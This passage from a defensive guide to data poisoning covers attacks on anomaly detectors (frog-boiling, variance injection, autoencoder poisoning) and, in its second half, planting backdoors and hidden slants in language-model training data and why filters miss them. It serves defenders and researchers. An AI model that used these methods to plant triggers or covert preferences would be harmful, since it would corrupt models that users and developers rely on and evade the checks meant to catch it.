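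It can also test smaller groups, because the limit depends on the poison's share of the group being tested. Accounts less than a week old normally post 2% of listings. If the attacker uses such accounts, about a third of the listings in that group are poison, and they can change its mix by up to 34 points. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. Testing ten fields in each of 40 groups means 400 tests a week, and if each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff must investigate about four a week.

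A patient attacker can avoid any sudden change by starting with a few listings and adding a few more each week. A comparison with the previous batch then shows only the latest addition. Researchers call this tactic frog-boiling, after the folktale that a frog will stay in water if it heats up slowly enough. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012) used the tactic to show the limits of anomaly detection in systems that estimate the distances between computers on a network.

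### Moving an average one record at a time

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how quickly such an attack can work. Their detector keeps an average of past records, called the centre, and accepts any new record within a fixed distance $r$ of it. Each accepted record $x$ then updates the centre $c$:

$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c)$$

Here $n$ is the number of past records that the average represents. The analysis assumes that the attacker always knows where the centre is, which is realistic when an outsider can observe much the same traffic as the detector.

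The attacker gets the most movement from a record at the very edge of the accepted region. It lies $r$ from the centre, so it moves the centre by $r/n$. The accepted region moves too, which means that the next record can lie slightly further out and move the centre by $r/n$ again. After $i$ records, the centre has moved by

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

radii. Suppose the centre for watch prices is 100, the radius is 30 and $n$ is 1,000. A listing at 130 moves the centre to 100.03, so the next can cost 130.03. After 5,000 such listings, the centre has moved five radii, to 250. The detector now accepts prices from 220 to 280 and rejects the genuine ones.

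The attack is much slower if the detector never forgets anything, because each new record then counts for less than the one before. The total movement is

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right),$$

so the attacker needs at least $n(e^{D}-1)$ records to move the centre by $D$ radii. For five radii, that is about 147,000 instead of 5,000. But the detector also adapts more and more slowly to honest changes, which defeats the purpose of updating it. A larger fixed window is a compromise. With $n$ at 10,000 the attacker needs 50,000 records, and the detector takes ten times as long to follow a real change in prices.

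Kloft and Laskov also looked at which old record the detector should drop when a new one arrives. Dropping the oldest record or a random one lets the attacker make the same steady progress on average. The attacker also advanced at a steady rate when the detector dropped the record most similar to the new one, a rule that seems safer because it preserves variety. Under this rule, the attacker advanced faster when the data had more features. They tested the rule on real web requests with 20 kinds of attack on web servers, and the attacker never had to add more than 35% of the number of records the detector started with.

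### Limiting the attacker's share and the false alarms

These calculations assume that no honest records arrive during the attack. In practice, each honest record tends to pull the centre back towards its original position. Suppose the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the records and has moved the centre by $D$ radii. On average, each new record pushes the centre out by $\nu/n$ and pulls it back by $(1-\nu)D/n$. The two effects balance when

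$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

The attacker's share of the records limits how far the centre can move on average, however long the attack lasts. With 1% of the records, the attacker can move it by about 1% of a radius. Moving it by one radius takes half of all records, and moving it by five radii takes 83%. Capping the attacker's share is therefore a stronger defence than keeping all past records, which only slows the attack.

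The limit depends on the attacker's share of the records behind that particular average. If the attacker puts all 1,000 listings into a category with 900 genuine ones, the limit is 1,000/900, or about 1.1 radii.

The formula also assumes that the detector goes on accepting honest records. Once the centre has moved far enough to leave some of them outside the accepted region, they no longer pull it back, and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second limit. If the detector rejects more than a share $\alpha$ of honest records, it stops learning and returns to an earlier, safe state. The average shift then stays below

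$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With 1% of the records and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, the attacker can move the centre by at most 1.5% of a radius.

For the 20 attacks on web servers, they calculated that an attacker would need between about 5.5% and 15% of the traffic, depending on how far each attack lay outside the accepted region. They simulated one of these attacks, which by their calculation needed 15.2%. It failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

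The second limit requires a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for instance for 24 hours, to collect enough to measure the rate before the detector learns from it. The marketplace could run each updated baseline on a set of verified listings. If the old baseline flagged 2% of them and the new one flags 4%, the marketplace should keep the old one and find out why. An attacker might trigger this safeguard on purpose to stop the baseline from adapting, so somebody needs to investigate each blocked update.

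### Making wild variation look normal

An attacker can also leave the average alone and increase the spread. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested this on traffic from Abilene, an American research network. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the traffic varied most and, like the subspace test described earlier, raised an alarm when traffic departed too far from them.

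The attacker plans to flood a victim with traffic along a route. In the week before, the attacker sends varying amounts of junk traffic along the same route. The detector learns that traffic there normally varies a lot, so the flood looks less unusual.

On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. One week of junk that increased traffic on the route by an average of 10% raised the miss rate to 24%. The attack worked best when the attacker could see the current traffic and add more junk at busy times, because this increased the variation more than adding junk at random.

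The attack was even more effective when spread over several weeks. The researchers assumed that the network's operator retrained the detector every week, after removing anything it had flagged. An attacker who increased the volume 5% each week had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) reports that such slow attacks need far less junk traffic and take only moderately longer.

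Giving the detector more directions to work with didn't help. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) instead changes how the detector measures variation, replacing variance, which a few extreme readings can dominate, with the median absolute deviation. Real traffic had more large deviations than a bell curve allows for, so *ANTIDOTE* also bases its alarm threshold on a Laplace distribution, which allows for more of them.

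With moderate amounts of junk, the original detector did little better than guessing. ANTIDOTE remained much more accurate, protected nearly every route, and did about as well as the original on clean traffic. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) add in *Integrity Attack Case Study* that, after poisoning, this kind of detector has a significantly lower false-positive rate than the original. As with other robust statistics, its protection probably still depends on most of the baseline being clean.

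### Whether neural detectors resist

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studies autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and then try to reconstruct it. In an industrial plant, an autoencoder trained on normal sensor readings reconstructs similar readings well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. An attacker who controls a water-level sensor might report a low level to make a tank overflow. To avoid an alarm, the attacker first sends a series of slightly false readings, each close enough to normal that the detector accepts it and learns from it.

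They tried this with ten attacks recorded at a water-treatment test plant. None worked at full size. Reduced versions of four got past the detector, but adding two related sensors to the model blocked three of them, and halving the alarm threshold blocked the fourth. Kravchik and Shabtai suggested that such detectors are hard to manipulate because physical laws link the sensors' readings.

Two years later, new tests largely reversed this finding. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) hid all seven of the attacks they tried on the same water plant when the detector processed two consecutive readings at once. When it processed 10 to 30, they still hid six. Hiding these attacks never took more than about 40 poisoned samples on average, and many took fewer than ten. The detectors already modelled three or four related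 sensors, so adding sensors was not enough to prevent this. Part of the difference may come from how they recreated the attacks. They altered normal readings, because the plant's recordings did not include the true values during an attack.

The researchers then tested poisoning on a simulated chemical plant, where it is harder because the plant's controllers react to each false reading, and poorly chosen samples can shut the plant down before the real attack begins. They had to train one model to predict how the plant would respond and another to predict when it would shut down. With 4 to 11 poisoned samples, they hid three of the four attacks completely. In the fourth, the detector raised an alarm only after the false readings had ended, just before the plant shut down.

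In these tests, the attacker knew everything about the detector. When the researchers used poison prepared for an autoencoder against a different type of network, it failed to hide the attack in all 70 tests, though it made the attack look less unusual.

That result suggests using more than one detector. On simple artificial signals, hiding an attack took 8 poisoned samples against a detector that looked at 2 readings at a time, 5 against one that looked at 22, and 62 against both together. Lowering the alarm threshold also helped, and on the water plant's data the threshold could drop to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms. Looking at longer stretches of readings made poisoning harder and only slightly reduced accuracy.

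### When the unusual records are the useful ones

New malware differs from old, so the most unusual programs are often the ones a malware filter most needs to learn from. Some security teams therefore use a drift detector to pick out unusual programs, have analysts check them, and add them to the training data.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks on both parts of such a system at once. To succeed, a malicious program had to look harmless to the filter and stay off the drift detector's list of the 500 most unusual programs. They poisoned both models with harmless, correctly labelled programs that contained a trigger, then added the same trigger to malware.

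Adding more poison sometimes lowered the overall success rate here, although it usually helps an attacker. One of the drift detectors, CADE, uses an autoencoder and flags programs whose compressed versions lie far from the average of every known class. To reconstruct many slightly different poisoned programs, the autoencoder has to keep their compressed versions apart, and they can't all fit near the average harmless program. It therefore learned to place programs with the trigger further out, where CADE was more likely to flag them.

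Making bigger changes to the malware could also backfire against CADE, but it worked better against a second detector, Transcendent. In these tests, Transcendent measured how far a program was from the boundary between harmless and malicious programs. By that measure, a program far out on the harmless side looks typical, however strange it is. This is a reason for the marketplace to include distance from the class centre in any drift test, as well as distance from the boundary. Including it gives less protection against an attacker who knows the attack can backfire and uses less poison.

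### Comparing with older data

To catch slow attacks, the marketplace could compare each batch with a frozen snapshot as well as with recent weeks. It could also add up small differences over time, as factories do when they check for machines going slowly out of adjustment. A common version, the cumulative sum test, uses

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k).$$

Here $x_t$ is a category's share in week $t$, $\mu$ is its share in the snapshot, and $k$ is a small allowance for ordinary variation. The test raises an alarm when the total $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. A single small rise disappears from the total if the share then returns to normal, but repeated small rises add up.

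Suppose a category normally holds 10% of listings. The allowance $k$ is 0.05 points and the limit $h$ is 0.5 points, while the other comparisons flag any rise of more than 0.3 points. Leaving random variation aside, they would flag three attacks as follows:

| Comparison | Jump of 0.9 points | Rise of 0.05 points a week | Lasting increase of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| With last week | Week 1 | Never | Never |
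| With the average of the last ten weeks | Week 1 | Never | Never |
| With a frozen snapshot | Week 1 | Week 7 | Never |
| Cumulative sum | Week 1 | Week 6 | Week 11 |

Comparing each week's share with the ten-week average doesn't catch the slow rise because the average rises too, so the new share is never more than 0.275 points above it. The attacker could continue for 18 weeks, until the category's share had risen by 0.9 points, the largest rise possible with 1,000 listings a week.

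A category that grows legitimately by 0.05 points a week would set off the same alarms. After a year its share would be 2.6 points higher, and the comparison with the frozen snapshot would flag it every week until somebody updated the snapshot. If staff update it without looking closely, a patient attacker gets the baseline they wanted. A comparison with the same week a year earlier updates itself and allows for seasonal changes such as Christmas shopping. But an attack that lasts more than a year also enters that reference data, just as a persistent attack defeats a vote among models trained on different weeks.

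The marketplace can use more than one reference. It can screen individual listings against recent weeks, which keeps false positives low, and use the snapshot and the cumulative sum to check whether those weeks have themselves moved too far.

### Capping what each source can contribute

When a batch test raises an alarm, staff still have to work out whether an attacker caused the change. A cap on each source, like the weekly limit on linked accounts described earlier, works even if nobody notices an attack. It also enforces the limited share that Kloft and Laskov's formula requires.

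Take the category with 900 genuine listings again, and suppose the attacker posts from 40 seller accounts, as before. The marketplace considers allowing at most nine training listings a week from each source, or 1% of the genuine total. If every genuine seller stays under the cap, the effect is:

| Rule | Attacker's listings used | Attacker's share of the category | Furthest average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
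| No cap | 1,000 | 53% | 1.11 radii |
| Nine per account | 360 | 29% | 0.40 radii |
| Nine per group of linked accounts | 9 | 1% | 0.01 radii |

An attacker who hides the links between all 40 accounts still has 29% of the category. The marketplace should also choose at random which listings to keep from each source. If it always kept the first nine, an attacker could put the most harmful ones first.

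Limits on how much each person can contribute need to cover labels too. In the campaigns against Gmail's filter, attackers falsely reported spam as legitimate, so the emails could be ordinary spam. Bursztein recommended limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further report from the same user. On the marketplace, this means capping buyers' complaints as well as sellers' listings. Otherwise a few buyer accounts could get hundreds of a rival's honest listings labelled "fraudulent", and the listings would still pass every check.

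## Screening text for language models

Unlike a marketplace listing, most text for language models has no price, category, seller or label to compare with past values. A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, largely from the web. Each document is a string of text with a web address, and it has no label because the model learns from the text itself.

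There is also too much text for people to read. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched part of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text. That part came from only two crawls of the web but held more than 443 million documents, which would take one person over 800 years to read at one a minute without stopping.

Developers therefore leave the selection to software. Many start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A typical pipeline extracts the main text from each page, drops pages in the wrong language, applies quality filters and removes near-duplicates. These steps are meant to make the model more capable, and any security benefit is a side effect. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes how developers compare filters by the test scores of models trained on the filtered text. It gives the example of Nemotron-CC,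 a dataset whose makers stopped applying the traditional filtering rules to text that a classifier had already selected. They kept more text, and the models did no worse. Developers could drop a rule that happened to catch poisoned text for the same reason.

### What each filter can detect

| Filter | Poison it can catch | Poison it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on length, symbols and repetition | Symbol strings, word lists, pages of links | Anything laid out like normal prose |
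| Perplexity under a reference model | Gibberish, a strange word in a short text | Fluent text, a strange word in a long text |
| Quality classifier | Clumsy or garbled writing | False claims in the style of a textbook |
| Word-frequency comparison | A trigger or name that recurs | Poison with no recurring word |
| Review by another model | Openly harmful or slanted text | Subtle errors, a slant spread over many answers |

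Perplexity measures how badly a reference model predicts a text. If the model gives the $i$-th of $N$ tokens a probability of $p_i$, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 50 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 50 equally likely tokens. Random tokens score far higher than normal writing. A single strange word is harder to notice because the score is an average. Suppose the model gives every ordinary token a probability of 1 in 10 and a trigger word a probability of 1 in a million. The trigger raises the perplexity from 10 to about 18 in a 20-token review, but only to 10.1 in a 1,000-token article.

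Text also has to be cleaned before it is tested. Zhang and colleagues generated nonsense web pages from old books, and 68% of them passed a perplexity filter with the HTML tags left in, because tags are very predictable. After they removed the tags, 1% passed.

A quality classifier learns from examples of good and bad text, and it can work well against undisguised poison. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes a backdoor planted through specially optimised texts. A public classifier from NVIDIA rated every one of them low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise them.

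Classifiers can also rank the wrong documents highly. *Gaperon* (2025) tested what happens when questions from well-known exams for language models leak into web data. One widely used classifier ranked all the questions from two such exams in the top 5% of documents. If a developer keeps only that 5%, the leaked questions become about 20 times as common in the remaining data. Planted text that imitates exam questions or textbooks might become more common in the same way.

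A word-frequency comparison is the closest of these filters to the batch tests described earlier. For each word $w$, it computes

$$r(w) = \frac{\text{count of } w \text{ in the new data}}{\max(1,\ \text{count of } w \text{ in the past data})}$$

and flags records that contain words with a high ratio. If the two datasets are the same size and "watch" appears 1,200 times in the new one and 1,000 times in the old one, its ratio is 1.2. An invented trigger word that appears 500 times in the new data and never in the old has a ratio of 500. This works best on small datasets. The web constantly produces new product names, usernames and spelling mistakes, and a trigger can hide among them.

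Another language model can judge what a text means, but running one on every document takes a lot of compute. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses less compute to filter out documents that could help somebody make biological weapons. A word list first clears about 92% of documents, and a trained classifier checks only the remaining 8%. This depends on knowing the dangerous subject in advance. Somebody looking for poisoned documents usually doesn't know what subject the attacker chose, so a word list could easily clear those documents.

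### How much planted text gets through

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate. The attacker posts comments on other people's web pages in the hope that some end up in training data. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers took archived pages, replaced existing comments with planted ones, and ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open dataset.

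| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| Rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| English-language checks | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All five together | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. But most of those attempts fail only because the page has no comment section. About 4% of the comments an attacker manages to post survive, so roughly 6,300 posted comments would be enough. Posting that many is harder than it may seem, because fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment sections accept comments without an account, and the simulation leaves out spam protection that isn't visible in an archived page.

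Planted comments had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. About 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the last three stages, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of page with its natural comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model repeatedly rewrite the comments using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. The likely reason is that the filters assess whole pages, so a short comment on a good page passes however it is worded.

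Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result with three poisoning attacks from earlier research. They ran each poisoned document and its clean original through reproductions of published pipelines. The survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and sometimes the poisoned versions survived more often. One attack put rare trigger words into film reviews. A perplexity filter removed a few more of the poisoned reviews than of the clean ones, but the published pipelines don't include one.

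Format affected whether pages passed the FineWeb filters much more than meaning did. Some website owners run "tarpits", programs that feed unwanted crawlers endless pages of generated nonsense. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the page format of one tarpit, and 92% of its pages passed the filters. When they removed the full stops at the ends of paragraphs, only 16% passed. Common Crawl had stored 36 pages from another tarpit in the two crawls they searched, and they found only one of these in the released FineWeb dataset.

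Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which protects well against triggers but poorly against propaganda. Graf and colleagues tried this on pages that had already passed the filters. Gibberish after a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents. When the poison paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the answer survived in 70% of documents but the trigger in only 7%. A plain claim that one company is better than another survived in 65%.

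Graf and colleagues suggest several defences based on where text came from. A pipeline could remove comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page. It could also compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. The earlier copies then serve as the past data, something like a baseline for each page. This comparison doesn't help with pages that are new or that belong to the attacker.

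### When a fixed number of documents is enough

Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on so much text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the source of the 250-document figure, tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of them received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and among these the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half were smaller models that received about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter.

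The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. At an increase of 50, the text was already noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, while 100 documents never worked reliably.

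Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack needed 0.1% of the tokens, poisoning the largest model would take about 155,000 documents of the same length. In fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from examples of good answers, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the smaller share of poisoned text.

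This weakens any check that works with percentages. In a collection of 443 million documents, 250 poisoned ones can't move any category's share by more than 0.00006 percentage points, so a batch test on the whole collection can't detect them. Random inspection doesn't help either. When 1% of listings were poisoned, a sample of 300 had a 95% chance of including at least one. Here, the same chance would require a sample of about 5.3 million documents.

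Filters that judge each document separately can still help, but the useful measure is how many poisoned documents remain. If a filter's detection rate is $d$, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the training data has to plant

$$\frac{250}{1-d}$$

of them. A detection rate of 90% raises the number to 2,500, and 99% raises it to 25,000. The size of the collection doesn't appear in the formula, so adding more clean text gives no extra protection.

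False positives matter less here than on the marketplace. Web text is plentiful, and pipelines already discard most of it, so a developer can set a strict threshold for common kinds of text. Languages with little text online are an exception. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker can saturate them more easily, and the developer has less clean text to spare.

The experiment shows less about whether a real attack would work. The poisoned documents contained long runs of random tokens, which a perplexity filter should catch easily. The researchers added them to the training data without testing any filters. They chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during pretraining. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules. Earlier work found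 such behaviour harder to plant.

The study also stopped before the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Graf and colleagues found that this stage can remove much of the effect. They trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival. Before fine-tuning, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the attacker's company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%.

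Backdoors may last longer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that they survived a full sequence of later training on clean data in models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which learned to operate a computer through typed commands. Here too, the researchers added the poison to data that had already been filtered, so the result does not show whether the poisoned documents would have passed the filter.

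Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. The defender can therefore apply filters that didn't exist when the attacker wrote the documents. But this only helps if the poisoned documents differ from clean ones in some way a filter can measure.

### Slanted answers that look ordinary

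Screening seems not to stop subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, according to Draganov and colleagues. A teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, generates data unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers becomes fond of owls too. The effect almost vanished when teacher and student came from different model families, which made the threat look limited.

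*Phantom Transfer*, the attack that Draganov and colleagues built on this idea, targets fine-tuning data and works across model families. A teacher model with a hidden liking for one of four subjects (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) wrote short answers to thousands of everyday requests, and the researchers removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. After training, the researchers asked each student model 50 versions of "Name your favourite…" and counted how often it named the subject. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

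Draganov and colleagues first checked their filters on an ordinary backdoor dataset, in which the poisoned records contained an invented trigger word. They then ran the same filters on the slanted answers:

| Filter | Overt backdoor caught | Slanted answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, compared with a standard dataset | 100% | 4.1–5.1% |
| Word frequency, compared with a clean version of the same data | Not tested | 4.3–5.4% |
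| Review by a model that didn't know about the attack | 100% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Review by a model with a full description of the attack | Not tested | 1.4–5.8% |

Even the low figures in the last column overstate how well the filters worked. The basic word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of clean short answers and the basic reviewer flagged 7.8%, so neither flagged poison at a meaningfully higher rate than clean data. Features such as code formatting triggered most of the word-frequency filter's flags.

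In another test, the researchers hid a code in the answers to harmless multiple-choice questions. A reviewer with the codebook caught all 1,035 coded answers and flagged none of the 1,035 ordinary ones, so weakness in the reviewing model does not fully explain why it missed slanted answers. The slanted answers apparently contain no comparable sign that a reviewer could look for in each record. The informed reviewer removed only a few answers from the pro-UK data, and one of them was "Charlotte Bronte", a correct answer to the question of who wrote *Jane Eyre*.

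Rewriting did more than filtering. Draganov and colleagues had another model paraphrase every answer, then trained two students on the result. For comparison, they trained the same students after removing a random 10% of the original data. The table shows how often each student named the subject:

| Subject | GPT-4.1, random removal | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 Mini, random removal | GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrased |
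|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

Paraphrasing weakened the effect in seven of the eight cases but never eliminated it. With only 50 questions per test, differences of about ten points could easily be due to chance, and the rise in the last row may be too. Because the slant survived a change of wording, it seems to lie partly in the choice of content. Answers to open-ended requests, such as for a story, carried the slant much better than answers to factual questions, which fits this explanation. The researchers have not identified the features responsible.

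Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two of the detectors described earlier, also failed. Both need poison to be a minority of the records, but here every record was poisoned by default. A classifier trained on real examples of the poison did only slightly better, stopping the Stalin attack completely but none of the other three.

A wholly poisoned dataset is an extreme case, but a realistic one for a company that buys all its example answers from one supplier. When Draganov and colleagues mixed poisoned answers with clean ones, the effect depended on the poison's share of the data, not on the number of poisoned records. Adding 2,000 slanted answers to 3,000 clean ones worked as well as adding 4,000 to 6,000. Defenders can therefore weaken the slant by diluting it, which doesn't work against backdoors because they need a nearly constant number of poisoned records whatever the size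 of the dataset. If the marketplace were training a shopping assistant, it could buy answers from several independent suppliers and limit each one's share. That would weaken a slant from any one of them, even if no filter could find it.

The attack was also unpredictable. The same pro-Reagan data made one student name Reagan 96% of the time and another only 6%. The tests covered short answers and simple preferences, so they don't show that an attacker could plant a more complicated behaviour this way. Draganov and colleagues thought the answers looked harmless, but they didn't formally test human reviewers, and a careful reader who compared many answers might notice a pattern that the automatic filters missed.

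### Well-formed text that is wrong

Poison Fountain, by contrast, uses errors that anyone who checks can find. Futurism reported on the project in January 2026. Its organisers want to damage language models, and they ask website owners to pass its output to AI crawlers. They promise "a practically endless stream of poisoned training data", including code with logic errors and other bugs.

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026 and had three people check a sample of 322. About two thirds of both the code and the text contained at least one defect. One program wrote an empty value when it had data and tried to write the data when it had none. One news story reported a baseball game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist.

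The filters for code hardly noticed. Zhang and colleagues used those behind StarCoder2, a model that writes software:

| Code | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 93.6% |
| Unfiltered files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code | 95.0% |
| The Stack, a curated collection of code | 95.3% |

Almost all the Poison Fountain code had valid syntax, and it referred to missing software libraries less often than the real code did. After filtering, 65% of the sampled programs that remained were defective, compared with 66.5% before.

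The filters behind C4, an older web dataset, let through 51% of Poison Fountain's text. FineWeb's filters let through 13%, and those of a third dataset, DCLM, only 0.1%. Nearly all the removals came from a rule that most words must contain a letter, which technical writing full of numbers and symbols often breaks. FineWeb's filters removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation, so the low figures don't mean that the filters recognised errors. Poison Fountain's text had a lower perplexity than normal web text (31 compared with 42), and a classifier for educational value gave it a slightly higher score.

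Other language models were also unreliable at checking this text. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the human checkers. The best agreed with the humans on 80% of documents, and all six missed many of the errors that can be found only by reading a whole document, such as broken logic. Searching for known examples doesn't work either, because the service generates new text for each request. None of the confirmed errors appeared twice in the 2,000 responses.

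Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain has harmed a model. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from the service, all from an address run by its developer. The researchers found none from the one independent site they checked, though commercial crawlers may have collected more without publishing what they store. The code would reach a dataset like StarCoder2's only if somebody uploaded it to a public repository, and at least one tool now automates the uploading. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the service's output.

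The 250-document result is probably weak evidence about this kind of poison. Those documents all trained the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Poison Fountain's errors are all different, so they don't reinforce each other in the same way and may affect a model much as ordinary mistakes in web text do. Enough of them could still lower the quality of the model's code.

Checking whether the content is correct would catch more of these errors than checking its form. A developer can run a program against tests, confirm that the functions it calls exist, and look up the facts in an article. These checks take far more work per document than counting symbols, so they suit small, valuable datasets better than a whole crawl. For the crawl, Zhang and colleagues suggest blocking the addresses that activists publish when they promote their tools. All three sources they found in Common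 Crawl had appeared in public posts, and blocking an address works no matter how well the text imitates real documents.

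## Handling flagged records and testing the screen

In an earlier example, the marketplace's screen wrongly flagged 2% of clean listings, which was enough to make most of its flags wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% instead and still catches 90% of poisoned listings. In a week with 1,000 poisoned listings among 100,000, it flags 900 poisoned listings and 4,950 clean ones, so only about 15% of its flags are right. If $p$ is the poisoned share of the data, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

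$$\frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}.$$

The share of flags that are correct falls quickly as poisoned documents become rarer. With 250 poisoned documents among 10 million, the same screen flags 225 of them and about 500,000 clean ones, so about one flag in 2,200 is correct. Catching all 250 would only improve this to one in 2,000, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would improve it to one in 220.

### Deleting, holding back or asking a person

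A flag is therefore weak evidence against any single record. The marketplace has several ways to handle its 5,850 flagged listings:

| Action | Poisoned listings still in training | Clean listings lost | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 100 | 4,950 | None |
| Train on them at one-fifth weight | Equivalent of 280 | Equivalent of 3,960 | None |
| Hold them until buyers have had time to complain | 100, plus any that draw no complaint | Few, but most arrive late | Little |
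| Have a person check each one | 100, plus any the checker misses | Any the checker wrongly rejects | 98 hours a week, at a minute each |

Deleting flagged records suits web text, because there is plenty of it and nobody could check so many flags. Reading 500,000 documents at a minute each would take one person about four years full-time. A reviewer who approved everything would be right more than 99.9% of the time, so managers might not notice if the reviewer stopped reading. Adding some documents known to be poisoned to the queue would reveal this.

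Lowering the weight of flagged records is a compromise that works better against some attacks than others. If the attacker wants to shift an average, reducing the records to a fifth of their weight reduces the shift to roughly a fifth. But a few dozen poisoned records can be enough to keep a backdoor working, and the down-weighted records still count as the equivalent of 280 at full weight.

Holding records back gives the marketplace time to correct false labels. It doesn't expose a backdoor, because buyers have no reason to complain about a listing for a genuine watch with a trigger phrase in its description. The marketplace should test held listings against both the current baseline and the one from the week they arrived. Otherwise an attacker who slowly shifts the baseline could get previously rejected listings accepted.

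The NSA and its partner agencies advise that "suspicious data should not be stored", which seems to rule out quarantine. Keeping such data out of the training database makes sense, but deleting it would destroy evidence. Methods such as SAGE need confirmed examples of poisoned data, and investigators need to see what a suspicious account posted. A separate store that no training program can read would preserve the evidence and keep it out of training.

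Staff can save a lot of time by reviewing accounts instead of listings. The attacker's 40 accounts each posted 25 listings, and the screen flags an average of 22 or 23 per account. An honest seller with 25 listings gets one or two flags. If false flags fell at random, only about one such seller in six million would get ten or more. But they don't, and an honest antiques dealer might have all 25 listings flagged.

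### Groups whose genuine data is unusual

As with the antiques described earlier, a low overall false-positive rate can hide heavy losses in a small group. Suppose the screen flags 800 of the week's 2,000 listings in a language that few sellers use, and none of the 800 are poisoned. Deleting them would leave the detector with only the listings in that language that are most like everybody else's.

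This would also conflict with other advice from NSA and its partners, who recommend training data that represents all the relevant information, because gaps can make a model systematically inaccurate. They recommend auditing the data regularly and recording biased outputs to guide those audits. For a screen, the equivalent is to measure the false-positive rate separately for each language, category and type of seller.

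Someone who reads the language could check a random 100 listings instead of all 800, and the marketplace could give each approved listing a weight of eight in training. The check takes less than two hours, and the group keeps nearly all of its influence on training. However, a poisoned listing approved by mistake also counts eight times, so the marketplace should cap each source's contribution before it applies the weights.

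### Checking records by their effect

Another way to judge suspect records is to train the model with and without them and compare the results on trusted test data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried this on SpamBayes and called it "reject on negative impact".

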